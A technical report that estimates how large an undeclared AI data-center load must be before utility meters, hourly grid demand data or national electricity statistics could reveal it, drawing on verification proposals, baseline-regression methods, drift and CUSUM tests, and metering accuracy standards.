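# How much extra electrical load utility metering and grid statistics can detect

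## The loads to be found and the records that might show them

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, run on clusters of specialised chips, with tens of thousands of chips at a modest site and hundreds of thousands at the largest. Epoch AI, a research group that maps the biggest AI data centers (the buildings that house the clusters), compares the electricity use of the smaller ones on its list to that of Albany, New York, and the largest to that of San Diego. Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on finding all such clusters, including any that a government or company has chosen not to declare. Electricity records are an obvious place to look, because power companies measure nearly all the electricity that crosses their wires, both to bill for it and to keep supply matched to demand from moment to moment. Could an outsider who suspects an undeclared cluster,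 but does not know where it is, find it in these records?

Other search methods leave much of the world's AI computing capacity uncounted, so a new method could add to them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search through news, permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and estimates that it covers 46% of that capacity in December 2026 (90% interval: 30% to 79%). Much of the rest is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden, since the group concentrates on large, recent sites. But Epoch AI notes that data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can together hold a significant amount of capacity.

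### Power, energy and the path to the customer

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount a 1 MW load uses in one hour. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 100 MW load running all year uses 0.876 TWh, and a 1 GW load uses 8.76 TWh. Comparing records often requires this conversion, because grid operators tend to publish hourly demand in megawatts and statistical offices tend to publish annual consumption in terawatt-hours.

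| Constant load | Energy per day | Energy per year | Share of average US load | Share of China's | Share of the UK's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.24 GWh | 0.0876 TWh | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 100 MW | 2.4 GWh | 0.876 TWh | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1 GW | 24 GWh | 8.76 TWh | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3% |

The shares are rounded and calculated from a comparison by Epoch AI (2025), in which 30 GW equals roughly 5% of average US grid load, 2.5% of China's and 90% of the UK's. A customer drawing 1 GW would be enormous in any country, but it would account for only about one part in 1,200 of China's average load.

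Average load is energy used divided by time, and peak load is the highest rate of use reached. A city's peak can be twice its average, because demand rises on hot afternoons and falls at night. The load of a cluster training a model is much flatter, staying nearly constant through day, night and season. Annual statistics record only energy, so they can show average load but not peak load.

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage, crosses transmission lines to a substation where transformers lower the voltage, and continues over local lines to homes, shops and small factories. A very large customer usually skips the last stage and takes high-voltage power through a substation of its own. Epoch AI uses the substation as one of three marks that identify an AI data center from above, since even a site that starts out on its own generators almost always gets a grid connection eventually.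 Utilities and grid operators keep meters at the plants, at substations, on the ties to neighbouring grids and at customers' connections. Some energy turns to heat in the lines and transformers on the way. Over any period, then, generation plus imports minus exports has to equal customers' use plus losses, and a cluster that draws from the grid has to be somewhere in that sum. (Generators on the customer's own side of the meter can take it out again.)

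### How much a cluster draws

The usual reference point is a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip whose computing capacity is now used as a unit, the H100-equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the cluster's power draw at about 130 MW, while *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts it at about 150 MW.

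The 130 MW and 150 MW figures both start from NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight of the chips. NVIDIA rates it at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, which gives 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips, rounded to 130 MW. Patel and Nishball reach the same 1,275 watts by adding 575 watts for processors, network cards and power supplies to the chip's own 700. They then add about 10% for storage servers, switches and other equipment outside these servers, which gives 140 MW, a little under the 150 MW they quote. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) also use 150 MW, and suggest 200 MW as a high-end figure if the operator uses denser hardware.

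None of these figures includes cooling. The computers and their network draw what engineers call IT power, but a utility's meter records facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses inside the site. Epoch AI assumes that facility power at full load is 1.2 times IT power for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for everyone else. At those ratios, the 100,000 H100s need a grid connection of roughly 170 to 210 MW. Patel and Nishball's annual figure of 1.59 TWh fits this range better than their headline number does. It equals a steady 182 MW, so it presumably includes cooling and very little idle time.

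Actual clusters are idle some of the time, and Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and Nishball's estimate, gives 50–60% for ordinary cloud computing and more than 80% for AI training. Applying the 60–80% range to a 170–210 MW connection gives an average of about 100 to 170 MW at the meter. An analyst who uses 150 MW will therefore not be far off, but only because that figure omits both cooling, which would raise it, and idle time, which would lower it.

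The largest sites exceeded the reference size long ago. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT power. For comparison, the table also includes two smaller sites, Colossus 1 (from Epoch AI's June 2026 entry) and a Chinese site (from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). The last column is the ratio of the two columns before it.

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | IT power per H100-equivalent |
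|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW |
| Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.23 kW |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW |

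Since facility power runs 20–50% above IT power, Colossus 2 at full load would need about 1.5 to 1.9 GW. The IT figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which here gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW. The site is also still growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile from August 2026, lists 946 MW and projects 1,531 MW for early 2027. A cluster like this joins the grid in stages over many months, so anyone looking for a single sudden jump in demand could miss it.

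The last column of the table matters because an agreement would probably limit computing, and a grid record contains only megawatts. The same computing capacity takes about two and a half times as much power on the Huawei chips at Horinger as on the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, so a hidden cluster of a given capability would be easier to notice if its owner could not buy the best hardware. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt. At that pace, a job that needs 130 MW today would need about 50 MW in two years, so the smallest cluster that could break a fixed computing limit is becoming harder to see on the grid. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is much faster than efficiency has improved, so the biggest clusters are becoming easier to see.

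Loads of 100 MW and 1 GW are sensible round-number targets, both measured as facility power averaged over time. With a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.3 and 80% utilization, an average load of 100 MW corresponds to about 96 MW of IT capacity. That would support about 115,000 H100-equivalents on hardware like Colossus 2's, or about 46,000 on hardware like Horinger's. A 1 GW load would support ten times as many.

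### The four records

Four kinds of record might contain such a load. Arrangements differ by country, so the entries below describe common practice, except for the one on US hourly data.

| Record | Who holds it | How often | Delay | How an outsider gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation and customer meters | The local utility or the transmission operator | Every few seconds to every hour | Almost none for the holder | By agreement or by intelligence collection; seldom by publication |
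| Regional hourly demand | Grid operators, and the agency that compiles their reports | Hourly | An hour to two days in the United States | By publication, where a country publishes it |
| Provincial and national statistics | Statistical offices and energy ministries | Monthly or yearly | Weeks to more than a year | By publication |
| Reported losses | Utilities and their regulators | Usually yearly | Months to about two years | Totals by publication; detail for single lines or substations by agreement |

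Hourly grid data are unusually open in the United States, and much of the world has no public equivalent. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects the data on a standard form from the 65 operators that balance supply and demand across the 48 contiguous states. Each operator is responsible for one balancing area and reports its demand, its own demand forecast, its generation and its exchanges with neighbours. EIA says it publishes demand within about an hour and generation a day later. For the largest balancing areas, it also publishes demand by subregion after one to two days. Most of the series go back to July 2015, so an analyst can compare a suspicious month with more than a decade of ordinary data.

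Substation readings are better evidence than published grid statistics, but much harder to get. A substation serves a town or an industrial district, so a new 100 MW load may be a large share of the power passing through it, but only half a percent of the load in a balancing area that averages 20 GW. A foreign inspector cannot download a utility's substation readings. Either the country agrees to provide them and someone checks that they are genuine, or an intelligence service takes them. Published statistics also need checking, since the government under suspicion may be the one that compiles them.

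Even honestly reported statistics seldom separate data centers from other customers. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to have the EIA set up mandatory reporting of data center electricity use, with separate figures for computers, cooling, power delivery, training and inference (running a finished model for users). Researchers now have to estimate these figures from patchy data. A mandatory survey would help analysts account for declared sites, leaving less load to explain, but it would not directly reveal sites whose owners don't respond.

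### What the verification literature claims

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements often mention power monitoring, by which they mean two different things. One is metering a site that inspectors already know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose power sensors inside data centers as one of six layers of verification, to check that the declared uses of the chips add up to the expected total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to recognise training from the facility's power alone. A training run alternates between heavy computation and lighter communication about once a second, and their method tracks that rhythm as it drifts. In simulation, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a 1% false alarm rate. It needs a meter that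 samples at least twice a second. An hourly record averages thousands of these cycles into one number, so it loses the rhythm and shows only the size and steadiness of the load.

The other meaning is a search of the grid for a site nobody has declared. Claims about this kind of search are much looser. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest getting grid data by espionage or placing devices to measure grid activity, then converting the energy that reaches a data center into an estimate of its computing. They concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, but they don't say how large. The hard part is picking out the data center's share of the energy, and the conversion assumes the analyst has already done that. Their precedent is the work of economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and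 suspected that the growth was exaggerated. The method is encouraging, but a national comparison is too coarse for finding a data center. One percent of China's average load is about 12 GW by Epoch AI's comparison, as much as twelve of the largest clusters worth looking for would draw.

Scher and Thiergart list power grid analysis among the tools of national intelligence. They expect a single site with 100,000 H100s to be detectable, but doubt that one with 5,000 would be, since it needs only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They don't calculate where between those sizes detection becomes possible. That threshold matters because the violation that worries them most is a state splitting 100,000 chips among twenty sites and training one model across all of them. This is largely why they would rather track chips from the factory than look for data centers.

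Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification and found that five include power monitoring. They come closest to naming a threshold. They judge that a utility can see a load of 10 MW, which they estimate at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that it is hard to tell from other flat loads. These include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals, cryptocurrency mines (137 known sites in the United States alone), and somewhere between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centers worldwide. Similar loads at 1 MW include hotels, supermarkets and cold stores, and at 100 kW they include millions of businesses.

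Koopmanschap and Barten also disagree with Wasil and colleagues about who could do the monitoring. Wasil and colleagues count it among the methods a country can use on its own, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs the utility's cooperation. They rate it as a complement to satellite images rather than a substitute. Much of the disagreement goes away once published regional demand, which anyone can read, is separated from substation meter readings, which people outside the utility can get only with permission or by theft.

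A customer's own meter will certainly register a 10 MW load, because the utility bills for it. Whether the same load would stand out at a substation that also serves 200 MW of homes and offices depends on how much the other 200 MW varies from day to day for reasons an analyst cannot explain. None of these papers estimates that variation, and counting smelters and hospitals does not measure it.

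## How to calculate the smallest load a record can reveal

Energy engineers have long had to estimate how much electricity a building saves after it is insulated. Comparing meter readings from before and after the work isn't enough, because the winter after may be milder than the winter before. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) describes the usual method. An analyst fits a statistical model to the building's consumption before the work, gives the model the weather after the work, and compares its estimate with the meter. An analyst searching for a hidden cluster does the same calculation but looks for consumption above the model's estimate instead of below it.

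The calculation goes in this order:

1. Fit a baseline model to a period before the suspected load appeared.
2. Measure the spread of its residuals, and how closely one day's residual resembles the next day's.
3. Choose how often the test may raise a false alarm and how often it must find a real load.
4. Calculate the detection limit from the spread, the number of days and the two error rates.
5. Add drift.

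All five steps use the same invented region as an example. Its load averages 10 GW, its daily residuals have a spread of 200 MW, and the analyst watches it for 90 days after a baseline period of several years. The limits for this region are calculated from assumed inputs and don't appear in any published study. Noise varies among real regions.

### The baseline model and its residuals

Gondian and Thiery's basic model for a building has a constant base load, a heating term that grows with every degree below one outdoor temperature, and a cooling term that grows with every degree above another. The analyst estimates five numbers: the base load, two slopes and two temperatures. Hourly data need a more detailed model. RMI (2017), an energy research group, describes one with 168 linked regressions, one for each hour of the week, each fitted to at least 52 data points from a year of readings.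 A model of a region's load also needs terms for holidays and preferably some measure of economic activity.

The analyst then runs the model on the later period, using the weather that actually occurred. Each day's residual is measured demand minus the model's estimate, so a new flat load adds the same number of megawatts to every residual. Without a new load, the residuals scatter around zero, and the rest of the calculation uses their standard deviation. It is best to measure this standard deviation on days left out of the fitting, because a model with many terms can fit its training data better than it predicts other days.

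A forecasting model that is continually updated on recent demand can be accurate but still be a bad baseline, because its forecasts will eventually include a new cluster's load. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, compared models of French national demand during the energy crisis of 2022–23. A static model had a typical error of 2.3 GW, while one updated on recent demand had an error of 1.4 GW. To detect a cluster, the analyst has to freeze the baseline and accept the larger error, or find better explanatory data. Doumèche and colleagues cut errors by roughly 10% with mobile-phone data on how many people were at work. A cluster employs few people, so data of this kind can improve estimates of ordinary demand without absorbing the cluster's load.

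### From the residuals to a detection limit

Suppose for now that the daily residuals are independent of each other. The average of n daily residuals then has a standard error (the amount by which the average varies through chance) equal to the daily spread divided by the square root of n. For the example region, that is 200/√90, or about 21 MW. Chance variation in such averages closely follows a normal curve. Sevlian, Patel and Rajagopal (2014), in *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model*, found that individual errors in day-ahead forecasts of Californian demand were also close to normal for groups of more than about 500 customers.

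The test raises an alarm when the average residual exceeds a threshold. If there is no new load, a normally distributed average lands more than 2.33 standard errors above zero 1% of the time, so a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.33 standard errors. A new load moves the whole curve upward by the size of the load. For 90% of the curve to lie above the threshold, its centre has to be another 1.28 standard errors higher. This gives:

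**Detection limit = (2.33 + 1.28) × standard error = 3.61 × standard error**

The test would miss a load equal to the threshold half the time, because half the curve would still lie below the threshold. The smallest load it can reliably detect is therefore larger than the threshold, although people sometimes quote the threshold as that load.

The same formula is standard in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check whether material has gone missing from a plant. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) uses a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, which makes both terms 1.65 and the multiplier 3.3. A plant would therefore need accounts with a standard error of at most about 2.4 kg to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

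If days were independent, the example region would have a detection limit of 76 MW, and a 100 MW cluster would show up in a region a hundred times its size, but that assumption is much too optimistic.

### Why 90 days count as 16

A model that underestimates demand on Monday will probably underestimate it on Tuesday too. A heat wave warms buildings gradually, a school holiday lasts a week, and a factory that stops for maintenance stays stopped for a while. Because the resulting errors persist from day to day, averaging reduces them more slowly than it would reduce independent errors.

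The usual correction assumes that each day's residual equals some fraction ρ of the previous day's, plus a fresh random error. The correlation between residuals is then ρ at one day's distance, ρ² at two days' and so on. All these correlations add to the variance of the average (the square of its standard error). Over a long enough period, they multiply it by 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …), which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The same result would come from having fewer, independent days:

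**Effective days = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)**

With ρ = 0.7, the 90 days are equivalent to 90 × 0.3/1.7, or 15.9, independent days. The standard error rises from 21 MW to 200/√15.9, or 50 MW, so the detection limit is 3.61 × 50, or about 180 MW.

Switching to hourly data would turn 90 observations into 2,160 but add hardly any new information about the average over the period, because the hours of one day resemble each other even more than neighbouring days do. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* (2017), written for the Bonneville Power Administration, also warns against using the simple correction on hourly readings, because an hour's error can be correlated with errors a day or a week earlier as well as with the hour before. For daily data, SBW Consulting suspects that the correction may instead considerably overstate the uncertainty. An analyst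 with several years of data can check this by measuring directly how much 90-day averages vary.

Published forecast errors are a poor substitute for residuals, because a day-ahead forecaster has seen yesterday's demand and can correct for yesterday's error, while a frozen baseline can't. This is why Sevlian and Patel's day-ahead errors could be almost uncorrelated even though the residuals have a ρ of 0.7. In the example, subtracting 0.7 times yesterday's residual from today's reduces the daily spread from 200 to 143 MW and removes the correlation. It also removes 70% of the cluster's load from each day's figure, so the detection limit is still 180 MW. Putting 143 MW and zero correlation into the formula without accounting for the missing 70% would give a false limit of 54 MW.

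### Why drift sets a floor

More days of data reduce the random part of the error but not the error caused by lasting changes in demand. After households buy heat pumps and electric cars, rooftop panels reduce demand on the grid, or a steelworks cuts a shift, a baseline fitted before the change will be wrong in the same direction for months. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for nuclear accounting software, draws the same distinction between random errors, which repeated measurement reduces, and the error of a badly calibrated scale, which is the same every time.

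If drift has a standard deviation of D megawatts and is independent of the random error, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

**Detection limit = 3.61 × √(standard error² + D²)**

Drift of 1% in a 10 GW region is 100 MW. Combined with the 50 MW standard error, the total error is √(50² + 100²), or about 112 MW, which raises the detection limit from about 180 MW to about 400 MW. Unlimited data would eliminate the 50 MW error, but the limit would still be 3.61 × 100, or about 360 MW. More data could even raise the limit, because drift tends to grow as the baseline ages.

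Errors in the baseline model behave similarly. SBW Consulting points out that a model whose slope is slightly wrong is wrong in the same way in every prediction, so monitoring for longer doesn't reduce the error. Using a longer baseline period reduces it, at least until the oldest years stop resembling the present.

Touzani and colleagues, whose 2019 study Gondian and Thiery discuss, tested models on 537 real commercial buildings that had supposedly undergone no energy-saving work. Even with the best method, ranges meant to contain a building's true annual consumption 95% of the time did so only 71% of the time. Touzani and colleagues blamed the way correlation between days was handled. Gondian and Thiery suggest that habits in some buildings may have changed between the two periods, which would be drift. Their own method gave ranges of about the right width for thousands of buildings simulated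 under controlled conditions. Under either explanation, a test designed to have a 1% false alarm rate could have a much higher rate on real data.

The safest way to estimate drift is to run the whole test on old data. The analyst picks a past period in which they suspect no hidden cluster, fits the baseline to the years before it, calculates the average residual over 90 days, and repeats this for every available period. EIA's hourly series are long enough for nearly 40 separate periods after a two-year baseline. The standard deviation of those averages includes both random error and drift, so multiplying it by 3.61 gives the detection limit. Forty periods are too few to measure a 1% false alarm rate by counting, so this method still assumes that the extremes follow a normal curve. *DA-LSTM* (Bayram, Aupke and colleagues, 2023) uses a related idea to decide when a load-forecasting model needs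 retraining. It compares each apparent change in demand with the distribution of earlier changes instead of a fixed threshold.

The table shows how changing one input affects the two limits for the example region. All figures are rounded to the nearest 10 MW.

| Change to the example | Limit without drift | Limit with drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 MW | 400 MW |
| 30 days of data instead of 90 | 310 MW | 480 MW |
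| 365 days of data | 90 MW | 370 MW |
| Day-to-day correlation of 0 instead of 0.7 | 80 MW | 370 MW |
| Day-to-day correlation of 0.9 | 330 MW | 490 MW |
| Daily spread of 100 MW instead of 200 MW | 90 MW | 370 MW |
| Daily spread of 400 MW | 360 MW | 510 MW |
| Drift of 0.5% instead of 1% | 180 MW | 260 MW |
| Drift of 2% | 180 MW | 740 MW |
| Baseline of only 90 days | 260 MW | 440 MW |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 220 MW | 490 MW |

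Without drift, quadrupling the data or halving the spread cuts the limit in half. With 1% drift, doing both would lower the limit by less than 10%, while halving the drift lowers it by more than a third. Analysts therefore gain more from explaining slow changes in demand, for instance by comparing the region with similar neighbours, than from building a more elaborate weather model.

The test can still detect a load below the limit, but not reliably. In the example, it would detect a 100 MW cluster 37% of the time without drift and 8% of the time with it. It would almost never miss a 1 GW cluster that ran throughout the 90 days.

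### Unknown start dates and slow ramps

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst knows when the cluster switched on. If it switched on halfway through the 90 days, averaging over all 90 halves its apparent size and doubles the limit without drift to 360 MW. An analyst who knew the date would average only the last 45 days, and the limit would be about 260 MW.

A change-point test searches for the date the load started. For every possible date, it compares the average residual before and after, divides the difference by its standard error, and keeps the date with the largest result. This search needs a higher threshold because the largest of many chance differences is bigger than a typical one. For example, searching three years of data in 12 separate 90-day blocks means dividing the 1% false alarm rate by 12. This raises the multiplier from 3.61 to 4.43, and the example's limits to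 about 220 MW without drift and 500 MW with it. Allowing the load to start on any day raises the limits only somewhat further, because neighbouring dates give nearly the same result.

Doumèche and colleagues ran such a test on French demand from 2018 to 2023, with a baseline fitted to the years before. The two most important changes it found were the first COVID-19 lockdown, dated to March 15, 2020, and the start of the energy-saving period on October 10, 2022. From then until March 2023, demand averaged 10.6% below the baseline, close to the grid operator's own estimate of 9% for the winter. The test can detect a large, abrupt change. But French demand averages roughly 50 GW, so the savings came to more than 5 GW, and a 1 GW cluster that opened the same month would have only made them look slightly smaller.

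Clusters seldom arrive all at once, as Colossus 2 shows. A load that grows steadily from zero over the 90 days averages half its final size, so the final load must be twice the usual limit to trigger an alarm. If the growth takes a year, the load averages only 12% of its final size over the first 90 days. The analyst can wait for the load to finish growing, but by then the baseline has had more time to drift.

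Cumulative-sum tests suit gradual changes better than tests that judge each day separately, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes this as their main use. The version that Bonner and colleagues use, called Page's test, keeps a running score:

**Today's score = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's score + today's residual ÷ spread − k)**

The allowance k stops ordinary noise from accumulating. It works best at half the shift the analyst wants to find, measured in units of the spread. Small excesses add up day after day until the score passes an alarm level h, so the analyst doesn't need to know when the shift began. The analyst can also run two tests side by side, one with a large k and a low h to catch sudden changes, and one with a small k and a high h to catch slow ones.

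The textbook settings, k = 1/2 and h = 5, produce too many false alarms for this purpose. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of one every 465 observations for a chart that watches for shifts in both directions. Watching only for increases roughly doubles the interval, but the chance of a false alarm in 90 days is still nearly 10%. By a standard approximation, raising h to a little over 7 cuts that chance to about 1% but delays detection of a shift as large as the spread by four or five days. These figures assume independent observations. If the residuals are correlated, the analyst first has to remove the predictable part of each one, as in the subtraction of yesterday's residual described earlier, or the score will climb on every run of bad days.

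No version of the test overcomes drift. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly accounts in which material equal to 0.3 times the standard error of one month's balance went missing every month. A cluster that runs all year has the same pattern. The false alarm rate was 5% for the whole year. Page's test detected the loss 71% of the time when errors in neighbouring months tended to cancel, but only 9% of the time when the errors had a lasting positive correlation of about 0.3, as drift would produce. With that correlation, even the best possible test, designed with full knowledge of the loss, detected it only 15% of the time.

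### Searching many places

An analyst who doesn't know where the cluster is will run the same test on many records. If each of the 65 US balancing areas is tested at a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 48%. To keep the rate for the whole search at 1%, each test's rate must be 1%/65, or about 0.015%. This raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.61 standard errors and the full multiplier from 3.61 to 4.89.

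This raises every area's detection limit by about 35%. For an area like the example region, the limit becomes 250 MW without drift and 550 MW with it. A search over 1,000 substations would raise each limit by 54%. The cost grows slowly because the normal curve falls off so steeply, provided the errors really do follow it that far out. Real residuals often have more extreme values than a normal curve predicts, so an analyst should treat thresholds of four standard errors or more with some suspicion. (What share of the alarms are real is a separate question, which depends on how common hidden clusters are.)

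### How noise grows with the area observed

Larger groups of customers are easier to predict, up to a point. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2017), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting on Varying Levels*, measured where that point lies, using a year of hourly readings from more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas & Electric in California. They formed random groups of between one and 100,000 households, forecast each group's demand, and divided the typical error by the group's average load W. This ratio, the coefficient of variation or CV, followed the formula:

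**CV(W) = √(α₀/W^p + α₁)**

The first term shrinks as the group grows, and p sets how quickly. The second term is constant and sets a minimum error. For a simple model that forecasts one hour ahead, with W in kilowatts and CV in percent, the fitted values were √α₀ = 53.8, p = 0.89 and √α₁ = 2.13. Sevlian and Rajagopal put the crossover between the two terms at about 2.2 MW, although their rounded values give about 1.4 MW. Above the crossover, the relative error soon levels off near 2.1%. The table applies the fitted values to five group sizes, the last of which is far beyond the range of the data.

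| Average load of the group | Relative error | Error in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 7.3% | 0.007 MW |
| 1 MW | 3.3% | 0.03 MW |
| 10 MW | 2.3% | 0.2 MW |
| 100 MW | 2.2% | 2.2 MW |
| 10 GW (extrapolated) | 2.1% | 210 MW |

The floor exists because some of the model's errors are shared across customers. If one family runs the dryer at an unexpected hour, another family's habits will probably balance it out, but a hot evening that the model fails to predict makes customers turn up the air conditioning together. A model that gets the typical daily pattern slightly wrong also produces shared errors. Independent errors add up only in proportion to the square root of the number of customers, while shared errors grow in proportion to the number itself, so in a large enough group nearly all of the error is shared.

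The exact floor depends on the forecasting method and how far ahead it forecasts. Better hour-ahead models had floors of 1.2% to 2.0%, and one of them reached 0.9% on small and medium-sized businesses. A simple day-ahead model had a floor of 6.5%, though Sevlian and Rajagopal note that carefully tuned forecasts do much better. None of these figures is a measured residual spread for a detector. Someone looking back at last month knows what the weather was, which removes one large source of shared error and should allow a lower floor than that of a day-ahead forecast. Hour-ahead models have an advantage over a frozen baseline because they use demand from an hour earlier.

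Above a few megawatts of load, noise in megawatts grows in proportion to the area's load, whatever the noise percentage. The detection limit does too, if drift and correlation stay the same in relative terms. In the example, the limit is 1.8% of average load without drift and 4% with it. A 100 MW cluster would therefore be detectable in an area with an average load of up to 5.5 GW without drift, or 2.5 GW with it. A 1 GW cluster would be detectable in areas with ten times the load.

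Searching in small pieces can therefore reveal smaller loads, even after correcting for the number of searches. Suppose the analyst had separate records for ten parts of the example region, each averaging 1 GW. Ten tests need a multiplier of 4.37 instead of 3.61, but each part has a tenth of the noise. The limit falls from 180 to 22 MW without drift, and from 400 to 49 MW with it. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Sevlian and Rajagopal's groups were random mixtures of homes or small businesses. A real district may contain a steelworks or a cold store whose operators make decisions that no weather model can predict, and a smaller district has less other load to dilute the effect of those decisions.

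## Reading substation and customer meters

The area served by a substation is usually the smallest for which a utility keeps a continuous record, so dividing a search into small areas helps most at this level. Metering equipment errors and unexplained variation in the substation's other load limit what an analyst can find in its readings. The equipment error is normally well below 1%, so the variation nearly always matters more.

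### How accurate the meters are

A meter cannot take the full current or voltage of a high-voltage line, so current transformers and voltage transformers, together called instrument transformers, supply it with small, proportional copies of both. The meter calculates power from these copies, and the transformers and the meter each add some error.

Standards bodies sort these devices into classes by the largest error they may have. ANSI, the American standards institute, has meter classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which must read within that percentage of the true value at full load. The classes had their own standard, C12.20, until ANSI merged it into its general metering code, C12.1, in 2024. The international standard IEC 62053-22 has similar classes, 0.2S and 0.5S. Its limits are strictest at a power factor of 1, as powerquality.blog's *Revenue Accurate vs. Revenue Certified/Grade* (2026) explains,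 and loosen as the power factor falls. (Power factor is the real power a customer uses divided by the product of voltage and current.)

IEEE standard C57.13 (IEEE, 2016) sets accuracy classes for instrument transformers, and IEC 61869 is the international equivalent. Billing normally uses the 0.3% class, and an IEEE supplement adds a 0.15% class. Current transformers are less accurate when lightly loaded. According to Continental Control Systems' *CT Accuracy Standards*, the permitted error doubles at 10% of rated current.

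Alberta's grid operator requires 0.2% meters and 0.3% transformers at any metering point with a capacity of about 1 MW or more, under AESO's *Section 503.17 Revenue Metering System* (2025). To combine such errors, Bonneville Power Administration's *Metering Application Requirements* (2024) squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

**Total error = √(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.47%**

On a substation carrying 500 MW, the combined error from the meters and instrument transformers is 2.3 MW. Bonneville's formula also includes error from converting the data, and the agency accepts a total error of up to 1%, or 5 MW. Its 0.1% meters with 0.15% instrument transformers would reduce the error to 0.23%, or 1.2 MW, not counting data conversion.

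The square-root rule assumes that the three errors are independent. If all three devices were at their limits in the same direction, the total error would be 0.8%, or 4 MW. *Instrument Transformer Errors* (2016), from PJM, which operates a large grid in the eastern United States, gives a 13-kilovolt example in which the transformers on all three phases have the same error. At a power factor of 1, the combined error is between 0.21% and 0.27%, depending on the current. At a power factor of 0.5, with current lagging voltage, it reaches 0.49%. Taking more readings does not reduce a shared error, and adding up substations may not either. For ten substations of 50 MW each, errors of 0.47% total 0.7 MW if they are independent and 2.3 MW if they are identical.

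A constant percentage error has little effect on a before-and-after comparison. If a meter always reads 0.47% high, a new 100 MW load appears as 100.47 MW. The error also varies little with current. In PJM's example, the error at a power factor of 1 changes by 0.06 percentage points between the lowest and highest currents, which is 0.3 MW on a 500 MW substation.

Equipment that someone replaces or recalibrates during the comparison is a bigger worry, since the readings then jump without any change in load. AESO requires an on-site test every two years for meters that average more than 20 MW, but the owner has to send in the results only if the error is as large as 3%. On a 500 MW substation, 3% is 15 MW. An analyst should therefore ask for the dates of tests and replacements along with the readings. (Constant errors matter much more when an analyst compares supply on one set of meters with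 sales on another.)

### How much the load behind the meter varies

The table gives the limits from the detection formula for substations of three sizes. The first two columns of limits use the inputs of the 10 GW example region: 90 days of data, a daily spread of 2% of average load and a day-to-day correlation of 0.7, with and without drift of 1%. The last column is for a much less predictable substation, with a spread of 5% and drift of 5%. All the limits are calculated from assumed inputs, not measured.

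| Average load | Limit without drift | Limit with 1% drift | Limit with 5% spread and 5% drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.8 MW | 3.7 MW |
| 100 MW | 1.8 MW | 4 MW | 19 MW |
| 500 MW | 9 MW | 20 MW | 93 MW |

The spread for a real substation may be more than 2%. Sevlian and Rajagopal give 1–2% as the usual forecasting error for substations and whole power systems, but a frozen baseline usually does worse, and a real substation's customers are not a random mixture. For example, a housing estate that fills up over a year can be several percent of a 20 MW load. The last column allows for this, but an analyst with the readings should measure each substation's residuals instead of assuming any of these numbers.

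Equipment error hardly changes the limits in the table. If a utility replaced all the metering equipment at the 500 MW substation halfway through, and the full 0.47% counted as extra drift, the limit with 1% drift would rise from 20 to 22 MW.

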